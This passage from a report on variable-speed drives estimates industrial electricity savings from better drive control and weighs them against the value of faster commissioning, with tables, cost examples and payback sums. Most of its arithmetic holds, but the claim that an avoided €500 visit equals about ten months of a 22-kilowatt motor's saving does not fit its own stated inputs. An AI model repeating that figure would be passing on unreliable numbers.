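| Fit drives to half of the remaining pumps and fans, by electricity use | 10.8 TWh | 25% | 2.7 TWh |
| Choose better targets on all existing drives | 7.2 TWh | 5% | 0.36 TWh |
| Improve control on all existing drives | 7.2 TWh | 2% | 0.14 TWh |

Improved control would save about 0.14% of industrial electricity, a twentieth of what the new drives would save. This estimate assumes that a quarter of the electricity passes through drives, and the saving would double if half did. It also assumes that every drive can accept the software, which older models probably can't.

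The same approach gives a likely saving far below the headline figure. If a quarter of the electricity used by industrial motor systems worldwide passes through drives, cutting that quarter by 2% would save 39 TWh a year. That is a useful amount, but it is about 0.15% of world electricity consumption.

### Faster commissioning

For many buyers, the time saved in setting up a drive may be worth more than the electricity saved. A 1.5-kilowatt motor running at full power for 4,000 hours a year uses 6,000 kilowatt-hours. Saving 2% of that is worth €24 a year at €0.20 per kilowatt-hour. If an engineer's visit costs €500, avoiding one visit is worth about 20 years of the energy saving. For the 22-kilowatt motor, avoiding the visit is worth about ten months of the saving at that price.

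Efficiency projects often have benefits that matter more than the energy savings. Werle and colleagues found that energy savings were sometimes a side effect, and that companies cared more about avoiding breakdowns, reducing maintenance and producing more efficiently. Yorkshire Water ranked lower energy use fourth among its five reasons for monitoring its pumps. In one project described in Natural Resources Canada's *Case Studies*, a plant saved $7,056 a year on energy and $70,210 on labour and scrap.

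Drive makers already compete on commissioning time. ABB's *STREAMLINED PRODUCTION* advertises ready-made groups of settings for fans, pumps and compressors, and the option of programming a drive before unboxing it. These features work well when the installer knows the application in advance. Luffy's software would help more where loads vary between sites or change later. Someone would still have to wire the drive, check the direction of rotation and set the safety limits, so the software might shorten the engineer's visit but not eliminate it.

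Easier commissioning could also save electricity indirectly if it led more plants to fit drives. Suppose a drive costs €5,000 to buy and install, including €1,000 for tuning, and saves €1,250 a year. It pays for itself in four years, or in 3.2 years without the tuning cost. That might change some decisions, but many pump and fan drives run without feedback and need little tuning. Space is another obstacle, and software can't remove it. New Energy World reports that conventional drives often need temperature-controlled cabinets, and a plant with hundreds of pumps may have no room for them.
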